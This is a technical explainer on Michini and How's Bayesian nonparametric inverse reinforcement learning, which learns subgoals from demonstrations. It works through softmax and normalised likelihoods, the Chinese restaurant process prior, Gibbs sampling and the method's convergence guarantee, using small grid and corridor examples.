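# Learning subgoals from demonstrations with Bayesian nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning

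## Why a task with several stages strains a single reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. The record, called a demonstration, is a set of state-action pairs, each giving a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. The result is a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how good it is from the demonstrator's point of view. A robot with a reward function can make a new plan when its surroundings change, which it could not do if it had only copied the demonstrator's movements.

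Most inverse reinforcement learning methods infer one reward function from the whole demonstration. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How (2012) proposed inferring several. Their method, BNIRL, splits a demonstration into parts and explains each part by a very simple reward, usually for reaching one place. Here, "nonparametric" means that the number of parts isn't fixed in advance.

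### Rewards and plans on a grid

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward R(s) for being in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Take a square room of nine cells, three by three. The agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and for simplicity its moves never fail. Put a reward of 1 in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else, and set γ to 0.9, so that a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its worth, two steps away for 0.81, and so on. An agent that sits in the corner forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. An agent one cell away can get 9. Here is the most that an agent can collect from each cell, its optimal value V*:

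| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Centre | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 |
| Bottom | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 |

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward from every state. The Q-value, Q*(s, a | R), is the discounted reward the agent can expect under reward function R if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. If moves always succeed, this equals R(s) + γV*(s′), where s′ is the cell the action leads to. In the centre cell, going up or right has a Q-value of 8.1, staying put 7.29, and going left or down 6.56, so both up and right are optimal.

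Planning here means computing these values. A standard method, value iteration, starts with a rough guess for every cell, then sweeps repeatedly over the whole room, correcting each cell's value from those of its neighbours, until the values stop changing. This is almost instant for nine cells but can take a long time for a large state space.

### From behaviour back to reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed this calculation to find R from the states, the actions, the rule for how actions change the state, and some observed optimal behaviour. However, R is not unique. If every cell has the same reward, say 1, then every plan collects 10, every action in every cell has the same Q-value, and any behaviour is optimal, including walking in circles and standing still. Because this constant reward fits every possible demonstration perfectly,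 it gives no information about any of them.

More data do not solve this problem, because the reward remains unidentifiable even when the observer has perfect information about the optimal behaviour (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). Michini and How describe two further practical difficulties. A demonstration may contain conflicting actions for the same state, and it is rarely clear how close to optimal the demonstrator was. Every method therefore has to add an assumption about what rewards look like. A common one is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features of the state, such as the distance to a landmark.

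In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) compute a probability for each candidate reward instead of trying to find the one right reward. Their opening example is a four-state process in which the same behaviour has at least three sensible explanations. The agent may keep returning to a state because that state has a high reward, or because one of the two other states it sometimes leads to has a high reward.

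The prior is how probable each reward function was before anyone watched the demonstrator. If most states probably matter little, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero. For planning problems, they suggest one under which most states are likely to have low rewards and a few goal states high rewards. The likelihood is how probable the observed actions would be if a given reward function were the true one. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

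For the likelihood they assume that better actions are exponentially more probable. Scaled so that the probabilities of all actions in a state add up to one, the formula is

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a | R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b | R)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β (Ramachandran and Amir write α) is the confidence parameter, which expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random. In the centre cell of the little room, with β = 1, the probability of going right is about 0.35 and that of going left about 0.07. With β = 5 the agent goes either up or right 99 times in a hundred.

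Suppose an observer knows that the reward is in either the top right or the top left corner and thinks both equally likely. The agent is in the centre and goes right. That move is 4.7 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so the probability that the reward is in the top right corner rises from a prior of 0.5 to a posterior of 0.82. If the agent had gone up, the observer would have learned nothing, since up is equally good for both corners.

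The sum is easy to compute with only two candidates, but if each of the nine cells could have any of ten reward levels, there would be a billion candidates. In practice, one therefore draws samples from the posterior instead of computing all of it. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler slightly changes the reward of one state at a time and accepts or rejects each change according to how it affects the posterior probability.

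Michini and How use a related technique, Gibbs sampling. It starts with any guess for all the unknowns. It then takes one unknown, computes the probability of each of its possible values given the data and the current values of the other unknowns, and draws a new value with those probabilities. It does the same for each of the other unknowns in turn, then repeats the cycle. After enough rounds, each combination of values appears roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

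The early rounds of Gibbs sampling still depend on the arbitrary starting guess, so people usually discard them. Many also keep only every nth round of the rest, because neighbouring rounds resemble each other. In his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, Michini (2013) concedes that there is considerable debate over whether these practices are justified, and that it has proved hard in general to say how fast a Gibbs sampler converges.

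### A round trip

Ramachandran and Amir also explicitly assume that the demonstrator follows a stationary policy, one that does not change over time or depend on earlier steps. This lets them multiply the probabilities of the separate actions as if the actions were independent. The assumption is harmless for many tasks, but not for tasks with several stages.

Michini and How's example is an agent on a grid of 20 by 20 cells that leaves its starting place, visits three other places in turn and comes back to where it began. They compare this to a common situation in robotics, where a machine sets out, does some jobs and returns. (How their method and its competitors fare on this loop is a matter for the chapter on the number of subgoals.)

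The difficulty is easiest to see in the nine-cell room. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and goes up to the top left. It then crosses through the centre to the bottom right, goes up to the top right, and returns through the centre to its start. The trip takes twelve moves and touches every cell. From the centre, the agent goes down on its first pass and left on its second.

Under a fixed reward on the current cell, the Q-values in the centre are the same on both passes, because they don't depend on whether the agent has already been to the bottom right. If down is strictly better than left the first time, it is strictly better the second time too, so both moves can be optimal only if they tie. Staying forever in the cell with the highest reward collects as much as any plan can, yet the demonstrator leaves it. Leaving can be optimal only if the next cell has the same reward, and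 so on along the route. The route returns to its start and covers the whole room, so every move can be optimal only if all nine cells have the same reward, in which case any other behaviour is optimal too.

A single reward function works slightly better for a loop that never crosses itself. By the same reasoning, all cells on the loop must still have the same reward, but cells off it can have a lower one. This keeps the agent on the loop but gives it no reason to go round in the demonstrated direction, since standing still or walking the other way would be just as good.

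An observer who assumes a single reward can always pick a different one and treat the moves that do not fit it as the demonstrator's mistakes. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) make this point in general terms in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, arguing that if the objective has stayed the same, a demonstrator who returns to a state and takes a different action can only be behaving suboptimally. That explanation is wrong when the demonstrator is doing exactly what they set out to do.

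One way to keep a single reward function is to attach rewards to actions as well as places, for instance by rewarding every clockwise move. This works for a simple ring, but it requires a reward for every step when four destinations would be enough, a redundancy that Šošić and colleagues object to. It also fails in the centre of the nine-cell room, where rewarding both "down" and "left" doesn't determine which move the agent should make next.

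The other repair is to add memory, so that the state includes the corner due next as well as the current cell. The two passes through the centre are then different states, and a reward for standing in the corner that is due produces the whole trip. But this increases the number of states from nine to 36, and would increase it from 400 to 1,600 in Michini and How's grid. If the agent could visit the places in any order and had to remember which ones it had visited, each additional place would double the number of states, so ten places would multiply it by 1,024. Building the memory also requires already knowing which places matter, which is what watching the demonstrator was meant to reveal.

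### The cost of one complicated reward

Besides the problem with loops, Michini and How argue that a single reward must be complicated to explain a complicated demonstration, and that searching for such a reward takes a lot of computation for two reasons. A complicated reward takes more numbers to describe, so there are more candidates to search through. Testing each candidate also requires solving the planning problem for it and comparing the resulting behaviour with the demonstration, and the usual methods repeat this at every step of the search.

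In his thesis, Michini ran Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on a simulated floor of five rooms with 225 cells, and had to infer a separate reward for each cell. The search needed roughly 600 steps to settle, and each step required solving a planning problem. A realistic state space would have far more cells, so the search would need more steps and more work per step.

The size of both computational burdens depends on the method, and both can be reduced. If the reward is a weighted sum of six features, only six weights have to be found, however many cells there are. This works only if the features can express the task, and features of the current place cannot express a round trip. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the computation spent on planning by starting each new plan from the previous one, which usually needs only small changes. In Michini's five-room environment, much of the search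 went into guessing rewards for cells that the demonstrator had never been near. When he concentrated the search on cells resembling the visited ones, it settled about ten times faster and mispredicted about half as many of the demonstrator's moves.

The amount of computation alone is a reason to search more efficiently. The assumption of a single reward is harder to fix. Even after his improvements to the Bayesian method, Michini counts this assumption as a key limitation of that method and of most others.

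Michini and How propose dropping the single reward function. They divide the demonstration into groups of state-action pairs and give each group its own reward, which can then be very simple. In the nine-cell room, the "down" in the centre goes into a group whose reward lies in the bottom right corner, and the "left" goes into a group whose reward lies in the bottom left, so the two moves no longer conflict. Each move has a probability of about 0.35 under its own reward with β = 1, and about 0.5 with β = 5, compared with 0.2 under the constant reward. A person could divide twelve moves by hand, but would have to decide how many groups there are and then find a reward for each. Michini and How aimed to have the algorithm do both from the data.

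## A subgoal as a reward at one place

Michini and How give each group of moves about the simplest reward that can still explain a direction of travel. It is a fixed amount C in one state g and nothing anywhere else:

R_g(s) = C if s = g, and 0 otherwise.

They call g a state subgoal, and C can be any positive number. The reward in the nine-cell room was of this kind, with g in the top right corner and C = 1. The restriction cuts the billion candidate rewards for that room to nine, one for each cell. An algorithm can therefore plan for every candidate once, before comparing them, and then look up the Q-values. Large or continuous domains need approximations, which are covered with the flying and driving experiments. Šošić and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that complicated behaviour can come from many subgoals instead of one complicated reward. The chapter on what a chain of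 waypoints leaves out covers how far that holds.

Sometimes the exact place doesn't matter, as when a robot low on power can use any socket in the building. For such cases Michini and How describe each state by a list of whole-number features. A feature subgoal is the set of all states that share the same list, and its reward is C in every state of the set. If the only feature is 1 beside a socket and 0 elsewhere, all the cells beside sockets form one feature subgoal. A state subgoal is the special case in which no two states have the same list.

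Michini and How tried both kinds on demonstrations that were not generated from subgoals. The grid had 20 by 20 cells and six features, each giving the distance to one of six landmarks. The demonstrator's true reward was a randomly weighted sum of those distances, and the data were five demonstrations of 15 moves each. Both versions ended up mispredicting as few of the demonstrator's moves as three competing methods that assume a single reward. The score counted only the moves from which the algorithms had learned, so it doesn't measure behaviour elsewhere on the grid. The test also somewhat favoured subgoals, because a weighted sum of distances usually has one best cell, and an agent that plans far ahead will tend to go there and stay, much as if that cell were a subgoal.

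### Goals, features and options

A subgoal has to explain only one group of moves, not the whole demonstration. On the round trip through the nine-cell room, the final goal is the bottom left corner, which doesn't explain why the agent went to the top right first. Within each group, though, the model treats the subgoal as the final goal. It computes Q-values as if the agent will go to g and collect C there for as long as it can, ignoring any later subgoal. The model will therefore treat a slightly longer path to one subgoal as a small mistake, even if the demonstrator chose it to make the next leg easier.

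When a reward is a weighted sum of features, every feature always counts, and the agent trades them off, for example distance from the road against closeness to the river. A subgoal, by contrast, has no weight and is the only one in its group. Features can help specify which states belong to a subgoal, as with the sockets, but then they only describe the place.

Subgoals are most easily confused with options, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* for courses of action that last many steps. An option has a policy, a set of states in which the agent may start it, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example of opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option is available only where there is a door, and it ends when the door is open. A subgoal is just the place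 to reach. Planning for it produces a policy, and stopping on arrival is the obvious termination condition, but R_g does not determine where the agent should start heading for g. Michini and How suggested that their method could be used to learn options from demonstrations, but left this for future work.

### The softmax likelihood in a corridor

Michini and How use the likelihood from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with the subgoal reward R_g. The probability of taking action a in state s is then proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a | g)), where Q*(s, a | g) is the action's Q-value under R_g. This is a softmax, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. As Šošić and colleagues point out, the formula models only the actions and takes the states as given. A demonstrator's presence in a cell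 is therefore not, by itself, evidence about where they wanted to go.

In a straight corridor, the formula gives the agent a lower probability of stepping toward the subgoal when it is farther away. The agent can step toward the subgoal, stay where it is, or step away, and every move succeeds. Let γ = 0.9, C = 1 and β = 1. As in the nine-cell room, staying at the subgoal forever is worth 10. One step from the subgoal, the Q-values are 9 for "toward", 8.1 for "stay" and 7.29 for "away", and the softmax gives "toward" a probability of 0.63. Eight steps from the subgoal, the Q-values are 4.30, 3.87 and 3.49, and the probability falls to 0.48, compared with 0.33 for a uniformly random choice.

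For an agent d steps away the general result is

P(toward) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k) + e^(−(1 + γ)k)), where k = βCγ^d.

Since β and C enter only as a product, doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the confidence parameter. Here are the probabilities of "toward" with β = 1:

| Steps to the subgoal | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

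The corridor, the best route and the difficulty of the task are the same in both columns. Only the size of the invented reward differs, yet the demonstrator in the right-hand column appears much more competent.

One could set C = 1 everywhere and adjust only β. Pitis shows that this loses nothing for any single softmax model, because choices depend only on the product of β and the scale of the reward, so no value of β can be called "right" until someone fixes that scale. But the convention doesn't give β the same meaning in every task. If the task ended on arrival, so that the agent collected C only once, "toward" would have a probability of 0.36 one step from the subgoal, instead of 0.63, with β and C still at 1. The meaning of β also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, which Michini and How use in their grids, the probability would be 0.66 one step away and 0.64 eight steps away,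 so distance would hardly affect it. These figures support the objection by Šošić and colleagues that the model offers no reference level for the demonstrator's uncertainty across scenarios.

The dependence on distance also affects where the algorithm places the subgoal. Suppose a recording shows an agent walking three steps right along the corridor, from cell 0 to cell 3, and γ is again 0.9. The three moves together have a probability of about 0.22 if the subgoal is cell 3 and 0.10 if it is cell 10. With equal priors, cell 3 is therefore 2.2 times as probable as cell 10, although all three moves are optimal for both and the agent may well have been on its way to cell 10 when the recording stopped. The strength of this preference also depends on the arbitrary C. The ratio is 2.5 to 1 for C = 2 but only 1.07 to 1 for C = 10, because with C that large the model gives optimal moves a probability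 close to 1 at either distance. Šošić and colleagues accept that one might want to favour nearby subgoals, but argue that such a preference belongs in the prior.

If an agent walks ten steps in a straight line, a single subgoal at the end makes every move optimal. Adding a second subgoal halfway makes the same ten moves 2.6 times as probable, because the early moves then have a closer target. A separate subgoal for each step makes them six times as probable. Splitting the walk therefore raises the likelihood, even though any observer would describe the walk as one piece, and the prior over partitions has to outweigh this increase.

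### Corners, borders and passages

Šošić and colleagues found another fault by plotting the posterior for a simple demonstration. An agent moves straight up through an open grid, and the observer tries to explain the moves by a single subgoal, with every cell equally probable beforehand. For several values of β, the softmax likelihood put a lot of probability on the upper border, the corners, and the cells near the end of the recorded path. One would expect the subgoal to lie in the upper part of the grid, near the vertical line the agent is following, with the probability falling off smoothly to the left and right.

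Šošić and colleagues trace this to how often an agent would visit g if it sought the reward there. Moves in their grid are noisy, and no action lets the agent stay put. An agent at a subgoal in the middle of the room has to leave and come back, whereas one at the border can bounce off the wall and often stays in the same cell. The agent therefore collects more reward from a subgoal at the border than from an equally distant one in the open, and all the Q-values for the border subgoal are larger. The researchers expect the same for passages, the cells an agent must cross to get from one region to another.

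Their explanation needs a correction. Action probabilities under a softmax depend only on the differences between Q-values, so large Q-values alone do not make an action probable. They say that if a system always drove the agent to the same final state, whatever it did, that state would have a high subgoal likelihood. But all actions would then have the same Q-value, and each would get the same probability as under random choice. The border effect arises because a larger value at the subgoal also increases the differences between the Q-values of actions elsewhere.

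A corridor with a wall at its right-hand end shows this. Here the agent can only go left or right, again with γ = 0.9, C = 1 and β = 1. If the subgoal is the end cell, the agent can push against the wall and collect 1 at every step, for a total of 10. If it is any other cell, the agent has to step off and on again, so it collects 1 at every second step, for a total of 5.26. A wall behind the subgoal therefore raises its value almost as much as doubling C would. The probability of a step to the right is 0.71 if the subgoal is the next cell, but 0.75 if it is the end cell five steps away. It is still higher for the end cell when that cell is seven steps away. Anyone who watched this agent take one step to the right would conclude that the end of the corridor was its most likely destination, partly because of the wall.

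If the agent could stay where it was, every cell in this corridor would be equally easy to occupy, and the border effect would disappear. Michini and How's grid does have a "stay" action. They also consider only states that the demonstrator visited as possible subgoals, which rules out unvisited corners. They assume that the demonstrator reaches every subgoal eventually, though not necessarily by the best route. In one of their experiments, the demonstrator headed for three subgoals in turn, and the algorithm recovered all three cells. So the border effect need not ruin the results when the conditions are favourable. However, restricting the candidates excludes the true subgoal if the recording stops before the agent reaches it, or if two recorded paths converge on it but neither gets there.

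### Rescaling the Q-values

Šošić and colleagues keep the softmax but rescale the Q-values that go into it. In each state, the worst action gets the value 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall in between according to their Q-values:

Q•(s, a | g) = (Q*(s, a | g) − min_b Q*(s, b | g)) / (max_b Q*(s, b | g) − min_b Q*(s, b | g)).

If all actions are equally good, the denominator is zero and every action gets the same constant, which cancels. Under the normalised likelihood, an action's probability is proportional to exp(β Q•(s, a | g)).

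This likelihood stays the same if one multiplies the whole reward function by a positive number x and adds any number y to it. To see why, take any policy and add up its discounted rewards under the new function xR + y. The sum is x times the old sum, plus y(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is y/(1 − γ). Since x is positive and the second term is the same for all policies, the policy that was best before is still best. It follows that

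Q*(s, a | xR + y) = x Q*(s, a | R) + y/(1 − γ).

We now substitute this into the definition of Q•. The numerator and denominator are each a difference between two Q-values in the same state, so y/(1 − γ) drops out of both. Each difference is then x times its old value, so x cancels in the ratio. If all actions were tied before, they are still tied. A negative x would fail because it would turn the best action into the worst.

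The practical gain comes entirely from x. Adding a constant reward in every state does not change the ordinary softmax policy, because it raises all Q-values by the same amount and cancels, although Šošić and colleagues also mention it as a problem. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the policy stays the same even if the offset to the action values differs between states, as long as it is the same for every action within a state.

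In the first corridor, the rescaled value of "toward" is 1 and that of "away" is 0. "Stay" gets (0.9 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. The distance d cancels because it scales all three Q-values by the same factor. With β = 3 the three exponentials are 20.1, 4.1 and 1, so "toward" has a probability of about 0.80 whether the subgoal is one step away or eighty. (At the closed far end of a corridor it would be 0.91, because moving away would then be the same as staying.) The size of C and whether the agent collects it once or at every step no longer matter either. β also now has the same meaning across tasks, because the best action is e^β times as probable as the worst (about 20 times for β = 3).

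The three steps to the right no longer favour cell 3 over cell 10, and an extra subgoal halfway along a ten-step walk no longer makes the walk more probable. In the corridor with only two actions, the preference for the end cell disappears. On the open grid, Šošić and colleagues found that the normalised likelihood reduced the false peaks at the borders and spread more probability along the continuation of the agent's path. They then added walls that divided the grid into corridors. A subgoal anywhere in the three right-hand corridors would explain the demonstration equally well, and the normalised likelihood gave high probability to all their cells. The ordinary softmax differed from this result even more than on the open grid, because the walls affect how often an agent returns to each cell.

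The drawback for an observer is a vaguer answer. If every cell further along explains the moves equally well, the posterior covers all of them, and only the prior or more data can narrow it. That seems right for a recording that may have stopped halfway, but it is less helpful if the recording ended because the demonstrator reached the subgoal.

### Near-ties and terrible actions

The normalised likelihood discards the size of the Q-values, and with it how much a choice matters. In a ring-shaped corridor of 41 cells, for example, the subgoal might be 20 steps away clockwise and 21 anticlockwise, so the agent's choice of direction hardly matters. The Q-values are 1.22 for going clockwise and 1.09 for going anticlockwise or staying put. With β = 3, the ordinary softmax gives the clockwise move a probability of 0.42 and the anticlockwise move 0.29. The normalised likelihood gives them 0.91 and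 0.045, as if taking one extra step were as bad a mistake as walking away from a subgoal in the next cell.

This also affects the inference. Suppose the agent goes anticlockwise. For a subgoal one cell further clockwise, the distances are reversed, with 21 steps clockwise and 20 anticlockwise, so the agent's move is the best one. Under the normalised likelihood, this move makes that cell 20 times as probable as its neighbour. Under the ordinary softmax, the ratio is 1.4. With the normalised likelihood, an observer would therefore become confident about which of two adjacent cells on the far side a person was heading for, even if the person had no particular reason to prefer either direction.

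Numerical error alone can cause the same problem. The special rule for ties applies only if the Q-values are exactly equal, but value iteration stops when further corrections become small, so two actions that ought to tie may differ in the ninth decimal place. Rescaling then turns their values into 0 and 1. A program can treat differences below some threshold as ties, but a sensible threshold depends on the size of the reward, which the method was supposed to make irrelevant.

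A very bad action causes the opposite problem. In the straight corridor with β = 3, "toward" is 4.9 times as probable as "stay". If every cell also has a trapdoor that takes the agent ten cells further from the subgoal, the trapdoor becomes the worst action and sets the bottom of the scale, even though the agent never uses it. The rescaled value of "stay" then rises from 0.47 to 0.85. This makes "toward" only 1.5 times as probable as "stay", and the probability of "toward" drops from 0.80 to 0.47. Under the ordinary softmax, adding the trapdoor would not change the ratio between "toward" and "stay".

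The ordinary softmax has a property that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that how much more often someone picks one action than another does not depend on which other actions are available. Pitis uses a version in which the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values. If there are at least three actions, and better actions are always more probable than worse ones, the softmax is the only rule with this property. A softmax with a fixed β always reacts to the scale of the reward, so no rule that meets these conditions can ignore that scale. Šošić and colleagues therefore could not have removed the dependence on C without giving up the independence from irrelevant actions.

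That independence is not always desirable, though. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase each other. A softmax gives the ten paraphrases 91 per cent of the probability only because there are ten of them. Similarly, on a grid with eight directions of movement, "up", "up and left" and "up and right" may be nearly the same choice if the subgoal is far above the agent. Pitis also proposes independence as a rule for designing agents, not as a finding about how people choose, so the normalised likelihood could violate it and still describe a human demonstrator better.

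It is unclear whether it does. Šošić and colleagues argue from intuition about subgoals, and only their grid plots show the effect of changing the likelihood alone. In their larger experiments they also replace the prior over partitions, and they credit the improvement to both changes together. The corridor calculations support using the normalised version for mazes and for recordings that may have ended early. They also give reason to keep β low on open ground with many routes of almost equal length, so that a step in a slightly worse direction does not count as strong evidence for a different subgoal.

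## The Chinese restaurant process and the number of subgoals

Extra subgoals can raise the likelihood under the ordinary softmax, so an algorithm that compared divisions by likelihood alone would tend to split a demonstration into many small groups. To prevent this, Michini and How use the Chinese restaurant process (CRP), a prior over partitions, which are the possible ways of dividing the recorded moves into groups. The CRP gives a low probability to any particular division into many groups, but it doesn't rule any division out.

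### The seating rule

The Chinese restaurant process is named after a story about a restaurant with an endless supply of tables. The first customer sits at the first table. Each later customer i has probability c/(i − 1 + η) of joining a table with c people and probability η/(i − 1 + η) of opening a new one. The concentration parameter η is positive, and a larger η makes new tables more likely. In BNIRL, the customers are recorded moves, the tables are groups of moves, and each table has its own subgoal.

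With η = 1, the second of three moves joins the first with probability 1/2. If it does, the third joins them with probability 2/3. If the first two sit apart, the third joins either of them with probability 1/3, or opens a third table with probability 1/3. This gives the five possible partitions the following probabilities:

| Partition | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1/2 × 2/3 | 1/3 |
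| {1, 2}, {3} | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 |

For N moves in K groups of sizes n₁, …, n_K, the seating rule gives

P(partition) = η^K (n₁ − 1)! ⋯ (n_K − 1)! / [η(η + 1) ⋯ (η + N − 1)].

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so it doesn't matter which moves are in which group or in what order they arrived. This property, called exchangeability, means that reordering the data doesn't change its probability. It simplifies the sampler but makes it harder to predict what the demonstrator will do in a new place.

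A second subgoal halfway made the ten-step walk 2.6 times as probable under the softmax, but dividing the walk also lowers its prior probability under the CRP. With η = 1, the prior probability is 1 in 10 for the undivided walk, 1 in 6,300 for the division into two halves of five steps, and 1 in 3.6 million for the division into ten single steps. The halved walk is therefore 630 times less probable a priori than the undivided one, which outweighs the factor of 2.6 that it gains in likelihood. However, the 511 ways to divide ten moves into two groups have a combined prior probability of 0.28, nearly three times that of the single group. The most probable division can therefore have a different number of groups from the most probable number overall.

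Customer i opens a new table with probability η/(η + i − 1), so the expected number of groups is the sum of these terms from i = 1 to N. For 75 moves, the number in one of Michini and How's experiments, the sum is about 1.5 with η = 0.1, 4.9 with η = 1, and 22 with η = 10. Michini's thesis uses the approximation η log N, which gives 4.3 for η = 1. The sum grows slowly with the length of the recording, reaching only 9.8 for 10,000 moves at η = 1.

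The number of groups in such a model is often called unbounded because no maximum is set in advance. Still, 75 moves can form at most 75 groups, and the number of different subgoals cannot exceed the number of candidate cells. The number of groups depends on η as well as the data, since the choice of η expresses an expectation about that number. There can also be more groups than different subgoals, because each group draws its subgoal independently from the same finite list and two groups may draw the same cell.

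The meaning of the number of occupied tables depends on what the customers represent. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015), the customers are whole sequences of behaviour that lead to the same destination, and each table has a sequence of subgoals. The number of occupied tables is therefore the number of different plans for reaching that destination, rather than the number of parts in a demonstration, as in BNIRL.

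### The model and its sampler

Let z_i be the group of move i, and g_j the subgoal of group j. The BNIRL model gives the actions a, the assignments z and the subgoals g the joint probability

P(a, z, g | s) = P(z) × ∏_j P(g_j) × ∏_i π(a_i | s_i, g_{z_i}).

The first factor is the CRP probability of the partition. The second is the prior probability of each group's subgoal, usually the same for every candidate. The third is the softmax probability of each action, given the state it started from and the subgoal of its group. An extra group therefore lowers the joint probability through both the CRP and the prior over subgoals. With ten equally likely candidate cells, the prior divides the joint probability by ten for each additional subgoal.

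Taken literally, the formula describes a demonstrator who uses the seating rule to choose a subgoal again before every move, then takes one step towards it, and so keeps changing course. The artificial demonstrators in Michini and How's experiments instead head for one subgoal until they reach it. The model can still divide their moves correctly, because the actions provide evidence about the subgoals even when the prior poorly describes when the subgoals change.

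Ten moves have 115,975 possible partitions, and each partition allows many combinations of subgoals. This is too many to enumerate, so BNIRL uses Gibbs sampling. Before sampling, it solves the planning problem for every candidate subgoal and stores the results. It then puts all the moves in one group with a randomly drawn subgoal. In each sweep, BNIRL draws a new subgoal for every group, given the group's current moves. It then removes each move from its group in turn and assigns it to a group again. Because the Chinese restaurant process is exchangeable, BNIRL can treat that move as the last customer to arrive.

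Suppose that nine other moves are in groups of six and three, and that η = 1. The move to be seated has a probability of 0.2 under the subgoal of the larger group and 0.8 under that of the smaller group. Averaged over all the candidates for a new subgoal, its probability is 0.4. The sampler multiplies each of these by the number of customers at the table, or by η for a new table:

| Choice | Size or η × action probability | Result | Chance of being chosen |
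|---|---|---|---|
| Group of six | 6 × 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| Group of three | 3 × 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| New group | 1 × 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The sampler assigns the move to the smaller group more often because that group's subgoal makes the move four times as likely, while the other group is only twice as large. In Michini and How's version, the sampler draws one candidate subgoal for the new group at random and uses its score. The chance of a new group is 0.18 if the drawn subgoal gives the move a probability of 0.8, but 0.01 if it gives the move a probability of 0.05. Šošić and colleagues instead average over all candidates in their successor to BNIRL, which is possible because the program has already stored the Q-values.

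In the same example, the chance of a new group rises from 0.10 to 0.53 with η = 10 and falls to 0.01 with η = 0.1. Michini reports much less sensitivity to η in an illustration with points scattered around five centres in a plane. The sampler found the right number of groups within 20 iterations, and its results were nearly identical for any η between 1 and 10,000. But that illustration has no demonstrator or actions. Points in well-separated clouds may be easy to assign to groups, whereas a single step on a grid often fits several subgoals almost equally well. The number of groups also depends on the confidence parameter β, as Michini later found with driving data.

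The step that draws a group's subgoal has an error in the 2012 paper. To score a candidate, the printed formula adds up the probabilities of the moves in the group. But the model assumes that the moves are independent once their subgoals are known, so their probabilities should be multiplied:

P(g_j | z, a, s) ∝ P(g_j) × ∏_{i in group j} π(a_i | s_i, g_j).

Suppose a group has 20 moves, each with a probability of 0.8 under the right subgoal and 0.4 under a wrong one. Multiplying these probabilities makes the right subgoal about a million times as probable as the wrong one. Adding them gives 16 against 8, so the sampler would choose the wrong subgoal a third of the time, even with a longer recording. The sum is probably a misprint, since Michini and How's own joint distribution contains the product, and Šošić and colleagues use the product in the corresponding step of their model. Anyone implementing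 the algorithm should also use the product.

### Subgoals only where the demonstrator has been

Michini and How restrict subgoals to visited states, and a state counts as visited only if the demonstrator took a recorded action there. If the recording ends with the step into the goal, the goal isn't a candidate subgoal unless the demonstrator had been there before.

With this restriction, the algorithm has to solve at most 75 planning problems for a recording of 75 moves, one for each different state in the recording, even if the state space has thousands of cells. Without the restriction, the grid of 20 by 20 cells would require 400. A larger state space still makes BNIRL slower because each plan takes longer. According to Šošić and colleagues, the computation needed for value iteration grows with the square of the number of states, so each plan would take about four times as much computation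 on a grid with twice as many cells.

This restriction prevents the model from finding a goal that the demonstrator never reached. If two recorded paths head for such a goal, the model has to explain them with two subgoals on the paths instead of one. Šošić and colleagues describe an agent that heads for a distant goal, is briefly distracted, and then returns to its plan. An unrestricted model can assign the same subgoal to the stretches before and after the distraction, but a restricted model may have to add a subgoal where the first stretch ends. The restriction can therefore produce too many groups as well as misplace the subgoals.

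Michini and How reply that their experiments show no loss of performance compared with other methods. This is weak evidence, because in the two experiments where they generated the demonstrations from subgoals, the demonstrator reached every subgoal. The restriction suits a teacher who deliberately shows a robot a complete task. It is harder to defend for a recording of someone who isn't teaching, because the recording may start and stop at arbitrary moments.

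### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Michini and How also prove that their algorithm converges. They define a loss that is 0 if every assignment and every subgoal is exactly right, and 1 otherwise. (The 2012 paper swaps the two values by mistake, and Michini corrected them in his thesis.) Their theorem states that if the BNIRL model generated the data, the sample with the highest posterior probability will minimise the expected loss as the number of iterations goes to infinity. One can find this sample by comparing the samples' joint probabilities.

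The proof has two steps. First, an answer's expected loss is 1 minus the posterior probability that it is entirely right, so the most probable answer has the lowest expected loss. Second, none of the probabilities the sampler uses is zero, so it can reach every possible answer and will visit the most probable one if it runs for long enough.

This is a fairly modest guarantee about the search, since the most probable answer may still be very improbable. If 20 moves could each belong to either of two groups with equal probability, there would be more than a million equally probable answers, and any one of them would almost certainly be wrong somewhere. Its subgoals might all still be correct, but that wouldn't reduce the loss.

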